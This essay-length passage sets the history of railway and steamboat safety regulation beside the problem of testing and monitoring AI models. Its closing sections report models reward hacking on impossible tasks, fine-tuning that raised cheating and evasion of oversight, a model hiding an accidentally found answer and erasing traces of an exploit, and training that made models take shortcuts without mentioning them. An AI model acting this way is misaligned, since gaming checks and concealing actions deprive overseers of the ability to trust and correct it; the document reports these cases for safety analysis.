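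Automatic couplers, which join wagons without anyone standing between them, made even less progress. In 1907 a joint committee of the department, the companies and the unions decided that fitting them to existing wagons was impracticable. Collieries owned many of the wagons and did not want to pay, and an automatic coupler is of little use if the next wagon has a different kind. Inspection also remained limited. Who Do You Think You Are? Magazine's *I heard the sound of the train* estimates that inspectors' reports from 1900 to 1939 cover only 3 per cent of accidents to staff.

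The Board issued its first rules under the Act in 1902. Deaths were lower in 1906 than in 1899, but the worker death rate had already been falling for a decade, so the Act caused at most part of the drop.

### Couplers in the United States

Congress forced railways to fit automatic couplers. Before then, American trainmen stepped between moving cars to join them with a link and pin, and worked the hand brakes from the roofs. *The Federal Railroad Safety Program* (McDonald, 1993) reports that in 1893 accidents killed one trainman in 115 and injured one in nine. Coupling accounted for 44 per cent of the casualties.

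In March 1893 Congress passed *An act to promote the safety of employees and travelers upon railroads*, usually called the Safety Appliance Act. It covered railways engaged in interstate commerce. From January 1898 their cars had to have couplers that locked on impact and that a man could release without going between the cars. Every train needed enough cars with power brakes for the driver to control its speed without help from men on the roofs. Cars also had to have handholds. A railway faced a $100 penalty for each violation, and if a worker was injured by an illegal car, it could no longer argue that he had accepted the danger by working with a car he knew was illegal.

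The railways asked for more time, and their federal regulator, the Interstate Commerce Commission, postponed the deadline to August 1900, more than seven years after the Act. In 1903 Congress closed a gap in the law by extending the rules to all vehicles used on interstate lines, including those making purely local journeys.

McDonald gives the number of trainmen and of coupling casualties for each year, from which the rates below follow.

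| Year | Killed in coupling | Injured in coupling | Killed per 1,000 trainmen | Injured per 1,000 trainmen |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1893 | 310 | 8,753 | 1.73 | 48.7 |
| 1894 | 181 | 5,539 | 1.13 | 34.6 |
| 1897 | 147 | 4,698 | 0.91 | 29.1 |
| 1899 | 180 | 5,055 | 1.01 | 28.3 |
| 1901 | 163 | 2,377 | 0.78 | 11.4 |
| 1904 | 269 | 3,506 | 1.06 | 13.8 |
| 1908 | 198 | 3,116 | 0.70 | 11.1 |

The largest fall in deaths came in the first year, long before the deadline for couplers. Business was depressed in 1894 and the railways employed 11 per cent fewer trainmen, so those who remained may have had fewer cars to couple. The 60 per cent drop in the injury rate between 1899 and 1901 is much better evidence that the Act worked, because it came around the final deadline and while the number of trainmen was growing. McDonald notes that better reporting may have hidden part of the later improvement.

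Aldrich writes that railways began fitting the new equipment after 1888 because it made them more productive as well as safer. The Commission's first accident statistics, published in 1889–90, then showed how dangerous coupling was. Some of the improvement would therefore have come without the Act. But American railways exchanged cars constantly, so a company that fitted automatic couplers got the full benefit only when the others did the same. This made a common deadline more useful for couplers than it would have been for signals, which a company could install on its own line without waiting for others.

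Britain, which had no coupler law, gives a rough idea of what might have happened in the United States without one. Coupling deaths among British trainmen fell by about a fifth, from 0.94 per 1,000 in 1889 to 0.74 in 1901. The American rate fell by more than half between 1893 and 1901, but it started much higher and fell only to about the British level.

American railway work remained dangerous after the Act. *Safety Appliances in Coupling Cars*, a newspaper account of the Commission's figures up to 1908, notes that trainmen's deaths and injuries from other causes rose steadily while those from coupling fell. The table of overall death rates supports this, with more trainmen dying per 1,000 in 1901 than in 1895.

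### Steamboat inspection

The United States had tried two kinds of safety law on steamboats half a century earlier. *Boiler Wrecks, Tainted Meat, and Other Red Flags* describes how Congress passed the first in 1838, after the boilers of the Moselle exploded at Cincinnati and killed about 150 people. Owners had to get a licence from an inspector appointed by the local federal judge. The inspector had to be satisfied that the hull was sound and the boilers safe, but the Act did not define "safe" or say how many lifeboats were "suitable". Judges knew little about boilers, and most people who did were disqualified from inspecting them because they had a financial interest in building them. In July 1852 the Henry Clay was wrecked on the Hudson with some 500 passengers and two lifeboats, which an inspector had presumably found suitable, and at least 70 people died.

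Congress passed a stricter Act 33 days later. It listed the materials that builders could use for boilers, required inspectors to test each boiler with pressurised water, and limited working pressure. Pilots and engineers needed a licence for the first time and had to show that they were competent.

Langlois, Denault and Kimenyi (1994), in *Bursting Boilers and the Federal Power Redux*, estimated how far passengers and crews travelled each year on the western rivers, where most of the explosions happened. They used this to calculate the risk per mile, which earlier historians had lacked. The table averages their yearly rates over five-year periods.

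| Period | Explosions per billion person-miles | Deaths per billion person-miles |
|---|---|---|
| 1834–38 | 22.6 | 250 |
| 1839–43 | 10.1 | 83 |
| 1848–52 | 8.2 | 105 |
| 1853–57 | 2.4 | 19 |

Langlois and colleagues conclude that the Act of 1852 had a dramatic initial effect and that the Act of 1838 did not. Their yearly rates imply 16 explosions and 238 deaths in 1852, against five explosions and ten deaths in 1853. Explosions per mile also more than halved after 1838, but the risk had been falling since the 1820s and 1838 was an exceptionally deadly year, so some improvement was likely even without the Act.

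They use this long decline to challenge the historian John Burke, who argued in 1966 that an unregulated system had failed until Congress stepped in. They argue that steamboats were becoming safer all along, as builders improved their boilers and government-funded research corrected false ideas about why boilers exploded. Several improvements spread shortly before 1852, including glass water gauges and a pump that kept boilers filled while a boat stood at a landing. They suggest that the research may have improved safety more than the regulations did.

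New equipment plausibly explains the long decline in explosions, but it is less likely to explain the drop in 1853. Builders adopted the equipment gradually, whereas explosions fell by more than two-thirds in a single year and stayed well below their earlier level for the rest of the decade. The new law also had failures. *The Practical Engineers' Rebellion* (Bernhardt, 2008) describes how working engineers revolted against one safety device that the Treasury introduced under it.

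The Act of 1852 still left enforcement to local officials. In April 1865 the steamboat Sultana, which had a badly patched boiler, exploded near Memphis, killing over 1,700 of the more than 2,400 people aboard. Congress responded in 1871 by creating a central inspection service with uniform qualifications for inspectors and power to limit passenger numbers. Langlois and colleagues' figures end in 1860, so they cannot show how many lives this third law saved.

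### What compulsion added in Britain

By February 1842, officials of the Board's Railway Department already claimed that their advice had helped reduce collisions, in a report reproduced on The Peel Web's *Railway accidents*. Trains or engines had run into others ahead of them 17 times in the eight months to April 1841, but only five times in the next nine months. The officials thought this fall was too large to be due to chance, and attributed much of it to the signals, tail-lamps and timetables they had recommended. If the 22 collisions had been equally likely to happen in any month, the chance of five or fewer in the last nine months would have been less than one in 200. However, the count began with the bad autumn of 1840, so collisions would probably have become less frequent anyway. The officials also acknowledged that drivers and companies were gaining experience.

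Historians have paid more attention to these early officials than to the later spread of equipment. Parris, in *Government and the Railways in Nineteenth-Century Britain*, follows the department in detail up to 1867 and covers 1868 to 1914 only in an epilogue. Esbester cites Parris, among others, on the companies' success in opposing intervention, and argues that the companies held off the state until Armagh by promising to act voluntarily. The officials of 1842 were more hopeful about what advice could achieve, but they were judging their own work.

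The 1890 returns provide a rough baseline for judging what compulsion added, because companies had not yet had time to carry out orders under the Act of 1889. Train accidents killed 18 passengers that year and injured 496. In 1897–1901, after the orders had taken effect, the yearly averages were about 15 killed and 598 injured, with perhaps a third more people travelling. Most of the fall in the injury rate had therefore happened by 1890. One year is a small sample, but this result is consistent with the spread of interlocking, most of which also happened before compulsion.

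Law still contributed to much of that earlier progress, through the inspection of new works and the published returns on old lines. Farr also credited the companies' fear of having to pay compensation when passengers died. The figures don't show how much each of these pressures contributed, or how much was due to the directors' own wish to run a safe railway.

Compulsion mattered most for the companies that had resisted these measures. They tended to have quiet lines, so even a large improvement in their safety would barely change the national rate. Yet the collision at Armagh, on one such railway, killed more people than the total number of passengers who died through no fault of their own in train accidents across the United Kingdom from 1897 to 1901. Such a company might run for decades without a disaster on that scale, with or without automatic brakes, so even separate accident figures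 for each company would hardly show how many accidents the orders prevented.

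## Railway failures that inspection could not detect

An inspecting officer could see that a junction had no interlocking or that a train had only hand brakes. But some railway failures were opaque, meaning that nobody could find the cause by examining the equipment with the knowledge of the time. Axles broke after years of good service, and bridges fell months after an officer had approved them. In this respect, early railways resembled AI models, whose workings are also hard to examine.

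### Broken axles

In May 1842 a locomotive axle broke on a train near Versailles, and about 60 people died. This was the worst of many such failures. *A History of Fatigue* (Schütz, 1996) mentions an engineer who by 1854 had seen a collection of hundreds, perhaps thousands, of broken railway axles.

These breakages puzzled engineers because the axles had been strong enough when new. Good wrought iron has a fibrous texture, a little like wood, but some broken axles looked crystalline inside. Most engineers therefore believed that years of vibration had turned the fibres into crystals, so the axle snapped under a shock it would have survived when new. Others blamed the earth's magnetism.

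William Rankine, a Scottish engineer in his early twenties, challenged the crystal theory in March 1843 in *On the causes of the unexpected breakage of the Journals*. He pointed out that an axle with crystals at the break might have had them there from the start. He described five axles, chosen from a large collection, that had broken after two to four years. Each had broken at the sharp corner where the journal, the narrow end that turns in the bearing, meets the thicker body. A smooth, fine crack, half an inch deep on average, ran all the way round the neck. It had apparently grown inwards until the sound iron in the middle was too thin to take the shocks. The iron was still fibrous in all five.

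Rankine proposed forging the journal with a wide curve at the shoulder instead of cutting a sharp corner. He had several axles made with one end of each kind and struck them with a hammer. The ordinary ends broke at the first blow, while the curved ends took five to eight. His advice was good, although a few heavy blows do not closely reproduce the effects of years of running. He explained the cracks less well than he described them, attributing them to fibres giving way where the body of the axle stopped them from stretching. At the same meeting another engineer recommended hollow axles, based on a different theory about vibration. As late as 1864 William Fairbairn, one of the leading authorities on iron, still thought the crystal theory "not improbable".

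### Wöhler's experiments

August Wöhler, an engineer on a Prussian railway, first measured the loads on axles in service. In the late 1850s he fitted carriages and wagons with a device that scratched the bending of the axle onto a zinc plate, and ran them for 22,000 kilometres. He then bent an axle with a known force to work out the force behind each scratch. The largest forces were about a third greater than those from the standing load. Bends that large happened less than once a mile, and the bearings wore out after about 200,000 miles. Wöhler concluded that an axle would be safe if it could survive 200,000 of the largest bends.

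He still had to find out how many bends an axle could survive, so he built machines that loaded test pieces repeatedly until they broke. By 1870 he had established that iron can break under many repetitions of a stress that it would easily bear once. The size of the swing in stress during each repetition mattered more than the highest stress. A connecting rod, which is alternately pulled and pushed, had to be 1.8 times as strong as a part that was only pulled.

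Engineers now plot such results as a curve, with the stress on the vertical axis and the number of load cycles before the part breaks on the horizontal. The curve slopes downwards, and for iron and steel it eventually becomes almost level, at a stress that the part can bear more or less indefinitely. Wöhler published only tables. His successor drew the first curves, and in 1910 an American, Basquin, described the sloping part by a formula:

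S = C × Nⁿ

Here S is the stress, N is the number of cycles, and C and n are constants found by testing, with n negative. If n is −0.1, for example, reducing the stress by a fifth makes the part last about nine times as long.

At the Board of Trade's request, Fairbairn tested a bridge girder and obtained similar results. *Experiments to Determine the Effect of Impact, Vibratory Action, and Long-Continued Changes* (Fairbairn, 1864) describes a wrought-iron girder of 20 feet span that he calculated would break under 12 tons. A water-wheel lowered a load onto the girder and lifted it off seven or eight times a minute, day and night. The last column of the table restates his results for a bridge that carries 100 trains a day.

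| Load | Share of breaking load | Times applied | Result | Time at 100 trains a day |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2.96 tons | A quarter | 3,124,100 | Did not break | 86 years |
| 4 tons | A third | 313,000 | Broke | 8½ years |
| 4.68 tons | Two-fifths | 5,175 | Broke | 52 days |

Fairbairn used the same girder in all three cases, repaired it after the first break, and had already put a million or more lighter loads on it before each failure. A new girder might have lasted longer under the two heavier loads, but the pattern is the same as Wöhler's.

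Fairbairn's girder would have passed an ordinary load test, like the one at Torksey, with any of these weights. Under four tons it sank by a fifth of an inch on the first day, 18 October 1861, and by the same amount on 18 December, after 237,000 loads. It broke on 9 January 1862. A girder with a small crack still has most of its metal to carry the load, so it bends much as before until too little sound metal remains. A load test shows whether a structure can bear a weight today, but whether it will fail from fatigue, as engineers came to call this kind of damage, depends on how many more times it is loaded.

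### The Dee Bridge, 1847

Robert Stephenson, engineer of the Chester and Holyhead Railway, had planned a bridge of brick arches over the River Dee at Chester, but he doubted the foundations and changed to cast-iron girders in three spans of 98 feet. When a load bends a beam, it squeezes the top and stretches the bottom. Cast iron resists squeezing well but is weak and brittle when stretched, so Stephenson reinforced each girder with wrought-iron bars meant to take the pull. *Life of Robert Stephenson by William Pole*, written by the engineer who had checked the Torksey calculations, traces this design to a bridge with a 60-foot span built in about 1839. At the Dee, each girder consisted of three castings bolted end to end.

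The government's inspector, General Charles Pasley, approved the Dee bridge on 20 October 1846. Penn State's *Dee Bridge Collapse* notes that the foundry had tested the girders only with stationary loads and had left out the weight of the timber deck and ballast. The girders sank by up to two and a half inches in those tests. Painters under the finished bridge measured deflections of three to five inches as passenger trains crossed, but Stephenson and his staff apparently never heard about these measurements.

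On 20 May 1847, cinders from an engine burned down a Great Western bridge. Four days later Stephenson looked over the Dee Bridge, found nothing wrong, and ordered five inches of broken stone laid on the deck as protection against fire. Six trains had crossed safely that day before the stone was laid. The next train had reached the middle of the third span when one of the girders broke. The driver felt the rails sinking, put on full steam and got his engine across. The carriages fell 36 feet into the river and five people died.

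Stephenson told the inquest that the girder had been strong enough, and that a tender had left the rails and struck it sideways. Other leading engineers, including Joseph Locke, agreed with him. Pasley, who had approved the bridge, now criticised the arrangement of the wrought-iron bars.

Henry Robertson, engineer of the Shrewsbury company whose trains used the bridge, thought the girder had been too weak. Grace's Guide's *Dee Railway Bridge* reproduces his calculation. By the usual rule, a girder should carry no more than a third or a quarter of the load that would break it, and Robertson put the safe load for a pair of these girders at 37 tons in the middle. The deck and a locomotive already came to nearly 42 tons, and the new stone added 12½. But this total of about 54 tons was only half the load he thought would break the girders at once. He attributed the rest to vibration and the pounding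 of the engine, and admitted that nobody could calculate how much they added.

Captain Simmons, later the inspector at Torksey, investigated for the government with the engineer James Walker. They rejected the theory that a sideways blow had broken the girder. They reported that the bridge was strong enough if the cast and wrought iron shared the load equally, but that neither metal was sufficient alone and it was very hard to make them work together. According to the National Transport Trust's *Dee Bridge Chester*, Simmons also suggested that repeated bending had weakened the girder.

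The jury found that the girder was too weak for fast trains. It had heard that more than a hundred bridges of similar design were in use or under construction, and it considered all of them unsafe. When Stephenson offered to alter the bridge to reassure the public, the foreman said he still would not travel over it.

By 1864 Pole was sure that Stephenson's reinforcing bars had increased the strain on the part of the girder that failed. The bars were attached to brackets about four feet above the ends of the girder. When a train pulled the bars tight, they drew the brackets together and crushed the top of the girder. Pole noticed that both breaks had the form typical of a beam crushed at the top. Apparently nobody had remarked on this in 1847, when few engineers understood these compound girders well enough to recognise the evidence.

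### The royal commission on iron

In June 1847, according to Hansard, the head of the Railway Commissioners told the Commons that engineers knew enough about how cast iron behaved under steady pressure, but not under heavy weights moving at great speed. The Commissioners asked every company for the dimensions of its iron bridges. Most replied, and their answers fill the three volumes of The National Archives' *Railway Commissioners Returns and Plans of Iron Bridges*. Companies were also to prop up any doubtful bridge and run trains over it slowly until more was known. A few days later the Commissioners said they were not responsible for the strength of iron bridges their officers had passed, because the officers had seen them only superficially and had no proper control over the design.

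The government appointed a royal commission of scientists and engineers that August. Captain Galton, who later wrote the Board's first list of requirements, was its secretary and carried out some of its experiments with Captain Henry James. They used steam-driven revolving cams to repeatedly press down and release cast-iron bars. When each press bent the bars as far as half their breaking load would, three bars broke after 490, 617 and 900 presses. When each press bent them only as far as a third of that load would, bars usually survived 10,000 presses and were then as strong as new ones in an ordinary test, though one broke after 51,538. These experiments came more than ten years before Wöhler's results.

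Two Cambridge professors, Robert Willis and George Stokes, worked on the effect of speed. *Railway*, an article in a reference work of the period, sets out their reasoning. A weight crossing a flexible beam travels along a shallow dip, and the beam has to push it upwards again, so it presses harder than it would at rest. They ignored the beam's own weight and derived this equation for the path:

d²y/dx² = g/V² − ga⁴y / (V²S(2ax − x²)²)

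Here y is how far the weight has sunk when it is a distance x from the end of the beam, a is half the beam's length, V is the speed, g is the acceleration due to gravity, and S is how far the beam sinks when the same weight stands at the middle. They could solve the equation exactly only in special cases. But if the path is close to the one the weight would follow at a crawl, the extra force at the middle is about 4V²S/(ga²) times the weight. For a span like the Dee's, sinking three inches under a train at 30 miles an hour, this is only 2.5 per cent of the weight. For a 20-foot bridge that sinks half an inch at the same speed, it is about 10 per cent, and doubling the speed would roughly quadruple it. On its own, this effect of speed therefore explains very little of the Dee collapse, although it had worried the Commissioners most.

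The commission, which reported in 1849, recommended that the greatest load on a bridge should never exceed a sixth of the stationary load that would break it, where the older rule had allowed a third or a quarter. An argument in Chest of Books' *How To Compute The Dimensions And Form Of A Girder Or Beam* supports the new figure. A weight placed suddenly on a light beam bends it as much as twice that weight placed gradually, so a sudden load of one-sixth of the breaking load has the effect of a steady load of one-third, which was about the most that the commission's bars could bear repeatedly. By Robertson's figures, a locomotive alone had put more than a quarter of the breaking load on the Dee girders.

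Stephenson told the commission that he welcomed a collection of facts but could not imagine building a great railway while "tied down by preconceived rules". Isambard Kingdom Brunel, engineer of the Great Western, warned that rules would turn the errors of the day into law and stop engineers from improving on them. The commission agreed that Parliament should not legislate on the form of iron bridges. The engineers' objection was sound for rules about shapes and materials, because wrought-iron girders, rarely used on railways before 1845, were about to replace the design that failed at Chester. It was less convincing against a rule requiring a safety margin, which left the engineer free to choose any girder that was strong enough.

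The Board of Trade later limited the stress on wrought iron to five tons per square inch, the figure Simmons had insisted on at Torksey. Fairbairn asked the Board where the number came from, but it only restated the rule. He complained that the rule did not make clear whether the bridge's own weight counted, and that a badly proportioned girder could meet it and still be dangerous. But his experiments supported the figure. His test girder survived more than three million loads at 4.62 tons per square inch and broke at 6.25. Fairbairn believed that Brunel had been prepared to load bridges to a third or even two-fifths of their breaking weight, the levels at which the test girder failed.

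### The Tay Bridge, 1879

Thomas Bouch's bridge over the Firth of Tay at Dundee was about two miles long, and its navigation spans stood on tall piers of cast-iron columns braced with wrought-iron ties. Hutchinson, who later investigated Armagh, inspected it over three days in February 1878. He ran six coupled heavy goods engines across at up to 40 miles an hour, measured how far the girders sank, and saw little sideways movement. He approved the bridge with a speed limit of 25 miles an hour, and wrote that he would like to return to watch a train cross in a high wind. He had not done so when the navigation spans fell in a gale on 28 December 1879, killing everyone on the train inside them.

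Hutchinson tested the bridge with weight from above, which could not show whether it would withstand a storm pushing from the side. The Board had no requirement for wind pressure, and British engineers had no agreed figure for it. Bouch had made no special allowance for wind, partly because of advice on another bridge that the average pressure would not exceed ten pounds per square foot. An inspector could hardly have tested for wind unless a storm arrived during his visit. Bailey adds that the department's task was to certify that a company had met the requirements of the Act, not to guarantee the standard of construction.

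The piers also had faults that the inspector was unlikely to find. Henry Law, an engineer who examined the remains for the court of inquiry, found columns of uneven thickness with air holes in the iron. Foundry workers had filled some of these holes with a paste of wax and iron filings that looked like sound metal. According to the Open University, the worst weakness was in the lugs, the projections on the columns to which the ties were bolted. The bolt holes in the lugs were conical and too large, so each bolt pressed on a very small area.

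Bouch argued that the wind had blown the last carriages off the rails and into the girders, much as Stephenson had blamed a tender at the Dee. The court rejected this and condemned the design and the workmanship. Two of its members, Colonel Yolland and the engineer William Barlow, wanted the Board to have rules drawn up for wind pressure, but the chairman, Henry Rothery, thought this was a job for the engineering profession.

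The Board appointed a committee, which in 1881 recommended designing railway bridges for a wind pressure of 56 pounds per square foot, with iron parts four times as strong as that pressure required. A wind of that pressure exerts a force of six tons on the side of a carriage 30 feet long and eight feet high, compared with little more than one ton at ten pounds per square foot. A bridge with the commission's safety margin of six against the weight of trains could still have had almost none against the wind, because a safety margin covers only the forces the designer considered.

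The court never established exactly how the spans came down. *Forensic engineering a reappraisal of The Tay Bridge Disaster* (2002) used surviving photographs and evidence to propose that fatigue was partly responsible. It suggests that a slight kink in the track made the bridge sway as trains passed, loose joints let the swaying grow, and cracks spread through the lugs until the storm broke them. This is consistent with the bridge surviving one winter and falling in the next, although the gale alone may have been enough to bring down such weak piers. The 1881 rule was useful either way, because stronger bracing resists wind and reduces stress from swaying.

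### Norwood Junction and the older bridges

Plain cast-iron girders, without Stephenson's bars, stayed in use long after the Dee collapse. *Railway* describes them as the cheapest and most common type of iron railway bridge even after the royal commission. On 1 May 1891, one of them broke under a Brighton express near Norwood Junction, in south London, but nobody died. The girder had carried trains for years with a large flaw inside the casting that no surface examination would have revealed.

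Any cast-iron girder could contain such a flaw, so inspecting the others more carefully would not have shown which were safe. Sir John Fowler, the engineer of the Torksey viaduct, reviewed the similar bridges and recommended replacing them. This was in effect a recall of structures already in service that had shown no sign of trouble. The Act of 1889 did not cover bridges, so the Board could not order companies to replace them.

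The Chester jury had called in 1847 for an inquiry to either condemn such bridges or prove them safe. The Commissioners had a list of the country's iron bridges by the end of that year, and could have used it to decide which to replace first. But the commission's advice was mainly useful to engineers designing new bridges.

### From failure to rule

The table counts the years from the failure that first drew wide attention to each problem.

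| Problem | Failure | Usable rule | Years |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fatigue in axles | Versailles, 1842 | Wöhler's limits on repeated stress, 1870 | 28 |
| Trains on iron bridges | Dee, 1847 | No more than a sixth of the breaking load, 1849 | 2 |
| Wind on bridges | Tay, 1879 | 56 pounds per square foot, with a margin of four, 1881 | 2 |
| Hidden flaws in cast-iron girders | Dee, 1847 | Replacement of existing bridges, recommended after Norwood Junction in 1891 | 44 |

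The 28 years for axles could reasonably be shorter, since Rankine had a helpful remedy within a year and Wöhler suggested a safe load in 1860, though he had to estimate part of it. The last row is the least exact, because the Dee girder failed from its design rather than a flaw in the metal. Even so, engineers giving evidence to the royal commission already knew that large castings often had hidden defects.

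Both quick rules were wide margins, which engineers could set before they fully understood the failure. A margin of six would have protected the Dee Bridge whether the cause was fatigue, the pounding of the engine or badly placed bars. But wide margins were expensive, and Fairbairn pointed out that unnecessary iron also adds to the load a bridge must carry. To reduce the margins safely, engineers needed tests that anyone could repeat, and fatigue tests were slow. Fairbairn's test of a single girder lasted from March 1860 to January 1862.

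Engineers could do such tests because iron parts are very similar to one another. They could recover a broken axle, make another of the same shape from similar iron, and expect it to fail in much the same way. Wöhler did not extend his results to cases where this was doubtful. He recommended a safety factor of two for ordinary strength and another factor of two for repeated loading, but only for plain shapes, and wanted separate tests for riveted joints and sharp corners. In 1876 he also proposed official strength requirements for the iron and steel that German railways bought, and steelmakers protested without success.

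French mail-coach companies in the early 1850s knew roughly when axles wore out, but not why. They replaced certain axles after 60,000 kilometres and inspected others for cracks after 70,000. *A brief historical overview of the fatigue of railway axles* (Smith and Hillmansen, 2004) explains that engineers came to understand fatigue as the start and growth of cracks only in the previous 50 years, largely through research on aircraft. Railway engineers now use a similar method, but they calculate crack growth to help decide how often to inspect an axle, and a small number of axles still break.

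## Why faults in AI models are harder to find and bound

Wöhler could load iron test pieces until they broke and use the results to set limits for axles he had never tested. An AI developer can copy a model perfectly and run thousands of tests on the copies in a day, but the results support much narrower conclusions. Sometimes nobody can find the cause of a failure in the model's weights. Tests can also miss a failure, a small change in how testers run them can make it appear or disappear, and an update can introduce a new one after testing has finished.

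### Learned numbers instead of designed parts

The designer of an interlocking frame gives every part a job, so if a lever moves when it should be locked, a fitter knows which bar to examine. Nobody assigns jobs to an AI model's weights. A very large number of them contribute to each answer, so a wrong answer usually can't be traced to a single weight or fixed by correcting a line of code.

Some of the usual methods of checking software fail on AI models. *Building Trust in Artificial Intelligence* (Lefebvre Renard, Lébé and colleagues, 2026), written by engineers at the train manufacturer Alstom, gives the example of code coverage, which measures how much of a program the tests have run. In an ordinary program, code that no test has run is an obvious place to look for faults. A typical neural network does much the same arithmetic whatever the input, so one test could cover nearly all of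 its code and reveal almost nothing.

Railways therefore use AI only where safety does not depend on it. For safety-related work, Lefebvre Renard and colleagues prefer models simple enough for an engineer to read, such as decision trees, and mention a 1991 rule-based interlocking program. This is good advice for a narrow job like interlocking. But no decision tree can write software or answer open-ended questions, so a regulator who required readable models would in effect ban frontier models.

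### How the test affects the result

An evaluation measures a model together with its instructions, its tools and the number of attempts it gets. A model that solves a problem on one attempt in ten will solve it at least once in 20 independent attempts about 88 per cent of the time. A tester who allows one attempt will therefore usually record a failure, even though an attacker who can make 20 attempts and check each answer would probably succeed.

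Testers can't be sure when they have finished drawing out a model's full ability, a process they call elicitation. *2025 pilot risk report* (2025), by the AI developer Anthropic, assesses whether one of the company's own models could sabotage its work. It claims that the model has only weak abilities to deceive on complex tasks, but adds, "We lack high confidence in our elicitation of these capabilities." This matters because an argument that a model is too weak to do harm depends on testers having seen its full ability.

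Instructions also change how often a model cheats. hugobowne's *Reward Hacking* summarises tests in which two Anthropic models received impossible tasks that they could appear to complete only by cheating. Testers ran the tasks with and without an instruction not to cheat.

| Task | Model | Cheating without the instruction (%) | Cheating with the instruction (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Coding | Claude Mythos Preview | 37.5 | 20.0 |
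| Coding | Claude Opus 4.6 | 45.0 | 37.5 |
| Using a computer's screen and menus | Claude Mythos Preview | 13.3 | 3.8 |
| Using a computer's screen and menus | Claude Opus 4.6 | 24.0 | 31.6 |

The instruction helped in three cases. In the fourth, Opus 4.6 cheated more often with it, perhaps by chance. Under a standard that allowed cheating in up to 30 per cent of these screen-and-menu tasks, Opus 4.6 would have passed without the instruction and failed with it. A usable standard would therefore have to specify the wording of the test as well as the limit.

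Tests can also overstate what a model can do. NIST, the American standards institute, reviewed records of earlier tests on agents (models that carry out tasks through software tools) and found that some had solved a task with information they would not have had in the real setting the test imitated. A model may also behave differently in a test than in ordinary use.

### Changes after testing

Developers often train a model further after testing it, and customers may do so too. *Supervised finetuning on low-harm reward hacking generalises* describes experiments with OpenAI's GPT-4.1. Reward hacking is a form of cheating in which a model scores well on a task without doing it properly. The researchers trained the model on examples of cheating that did only minor harm. Its rate of successful cheating on tasks where cheating meant serious harm then rose from 28 to 78 per cent. In a second experiment,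 they trained it only on tasks with no oversight, and its rate of successful cheating on tasks where it had to evade oversight rose from 23 to 50 per cent. All the tasks were artificial and similar in structure, so the effect may be weaker in practice.

Adding a siding to a railway left the rest of the line as it was, but further training of an AI model alters weights that the model also uses for other work, so a change made for one purpose can affect its behaviour elsewhere. New tools also change what the system can do. A model that could only write an email during testing can send one once a customer connects it to a mail program.

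*Safety cases for frontier AI* (Buhl, Sett and colleagues, 2024) suggests putting an expiry condition on any argument that a model is safe. In its example, the developer allows for a year of expected gains from better prompts and supporting software, and for further training that uses about 10 per cent of the computing used in the original training. Beyond those margins, the developer must make the argument again. This is a sensible way to deal with growing ability, but it could miss changes in behaviour. Training a model on examples of minor cheating would use far less than 10 per cent of the original computing, so the developer would not have to make the argument again.

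### Looking inside a model

As a model processes text, it computes long lists of intermediate numbers called activations. Interpretability researchers try to find out what these represent by looking for patterns, called features, that tend to appear when the text involves a particular concept. They can then strengthen or suppress a feature to see whether the output changes, which is better evidence of what the feature represents than the pattern alone.

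akulakov, in *Claude Mythos Preview hides its reasoning*, a commentary on Anthropic's tests, describes several episodes with earlier versions of that model. In one, the model came across the answer to a restricted question because it had searched a database too broadly. It did not report the accident, but submitted the answer with a deliberately widened margin of error. In another, it exploited a flaw in file editing and then removed the traces from the project's history. During these episodes, features that researchers associated with concealment and avoiding suspicion were active while, in akulakov's account, the model's written reasoning looked clean. The account is not entirely consistent, since it also quotes the model's reasoning that the margin should be "tight but not implausibly tight".

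Features like these are most useful to investigators who already know that something went wrong, much as Rankine could describe the crack in an axle once it had broken. They are much less useful for approving a model in advance. Researchers name a feature after the texts that activate it, so a feature for concealment might also be active when the model is only summarising a detective story. Even if no such feature is active, the model may still be concealing something through a mechanism that researchers have not identified. Finding a feature also does not show how often the model will misbehave over millions of uses.

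Simpler tools rank the facts that most influenced a model's decision. Lefebvre Renard and colleagues warn that such rankings only approximate the model's reasoning. They describe a model that uses nine facts to predict whether a passenger will choose an express or a local train. If some of those facts rise and fall together, as trip length and fare might, the ranking can be misleading about which one mattered.

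Researchers have also traced behaviour, less precisely, to a stage of training. *SFT drives Gemini's safety properties* identifies supervised fine-tuning, in which a model learns from examples of good answers, as a particularly effective stage for changing the safety behaviour of Google's Gemini models. A developer can act on this without knowing which weights are responsible, just as the French mail-coach companies replaced axles on a schedule without knowing why they wore out.

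### When written reasoning stops being a guide

Many models write out their reasoning before they answer, and this reasoning is much easier to read than features. The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests frontier models, describes the usual approach to monitoring in *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026). One model reads another's actions and written reasoning and tries to stop it before it causes harm. AISI considers such oversight essential because developers can't yet guarantee that agents will always behave as intended.

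A training run at Google shows how easily a developer can make a model's written reasoning less reliable as evidence. Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026), quoted by Cheng (2026) in *Vincent Cheng's Shortform*, describes a penalty for taking shortcuts that applied to both the model's written reasoning and its actions. Over the run, words associated with shortcuts became 61 per cent less frequent in the reasoning, but signs of shortcuts in the solutions became 26 per cent more common. The share of shortcuts the model took without mentioning them rose from 11.2 to 36.4 per cent.

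If the signs are a fair measure of actual shortcuts, then for every 100 shortcuts at the start of the run there were 126 at the end, and the number of silent ones roughly quadrupled, from 11 to 46. Someone who judged the run by its vocabulary would have concluded that the problem had more than halved.

This was one small run, and Google did not use it for any released model. Google compared it with a similar run in which the penalty ignored the reasoning, and that model kept mentioning shortcuts about as often as before. Penalizing the reasoning is therefore the likely reason the first model mentioned them less. The penalty hid the shortcuts much as wax and iron filings hid the holes in the Tay Bridge's columns from anyone looking at the surface.

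### What a clean set of trials can prove

If nobody can find the cause of a failure inside a model, a tester can still count how often it happens. Suppose that a model fails with probability p on each use, independently of every other use. The chance that it gets through n trials without failing is (1 − p)ⁿ. The 95 per cent upper bound on p is the value at which this chance falls to 5 per cent:

(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05

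Taking natural logarithms of both sides gives n × ln(1 − p) ≈ −3. When p is small, ln(1 − p) is very close to −p, so:

p ≈ 3/n

If the failure rate were any higher, the chance of seeing no failures in n trials would be less than one in 20. The table applies the formula to a model that people use 100 million times a day.

| Trials without a failure | Upper bound on the failure rate | Failures a day that the result still allows |
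|---|---|---|
| 300 | 1 in 100 | 1,000,000 |
| 10,000 | 3 in 10,000 | 30,000 |
| 1,000,000 | 3 in 1,000,000 | 300 |
| 300,000,000 | 1 in 100,000,000 | 1 |

These are upper bounds, and the true number of failures could be zero. But a developer that reported 10,000 clean trials could not rule out 30,000 failures a day. That many might be tolerable if the failures were clumsy translations, but it would be a disaster if they were usable sets of instructions for a weapon.

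### Independent trials and representative inputs

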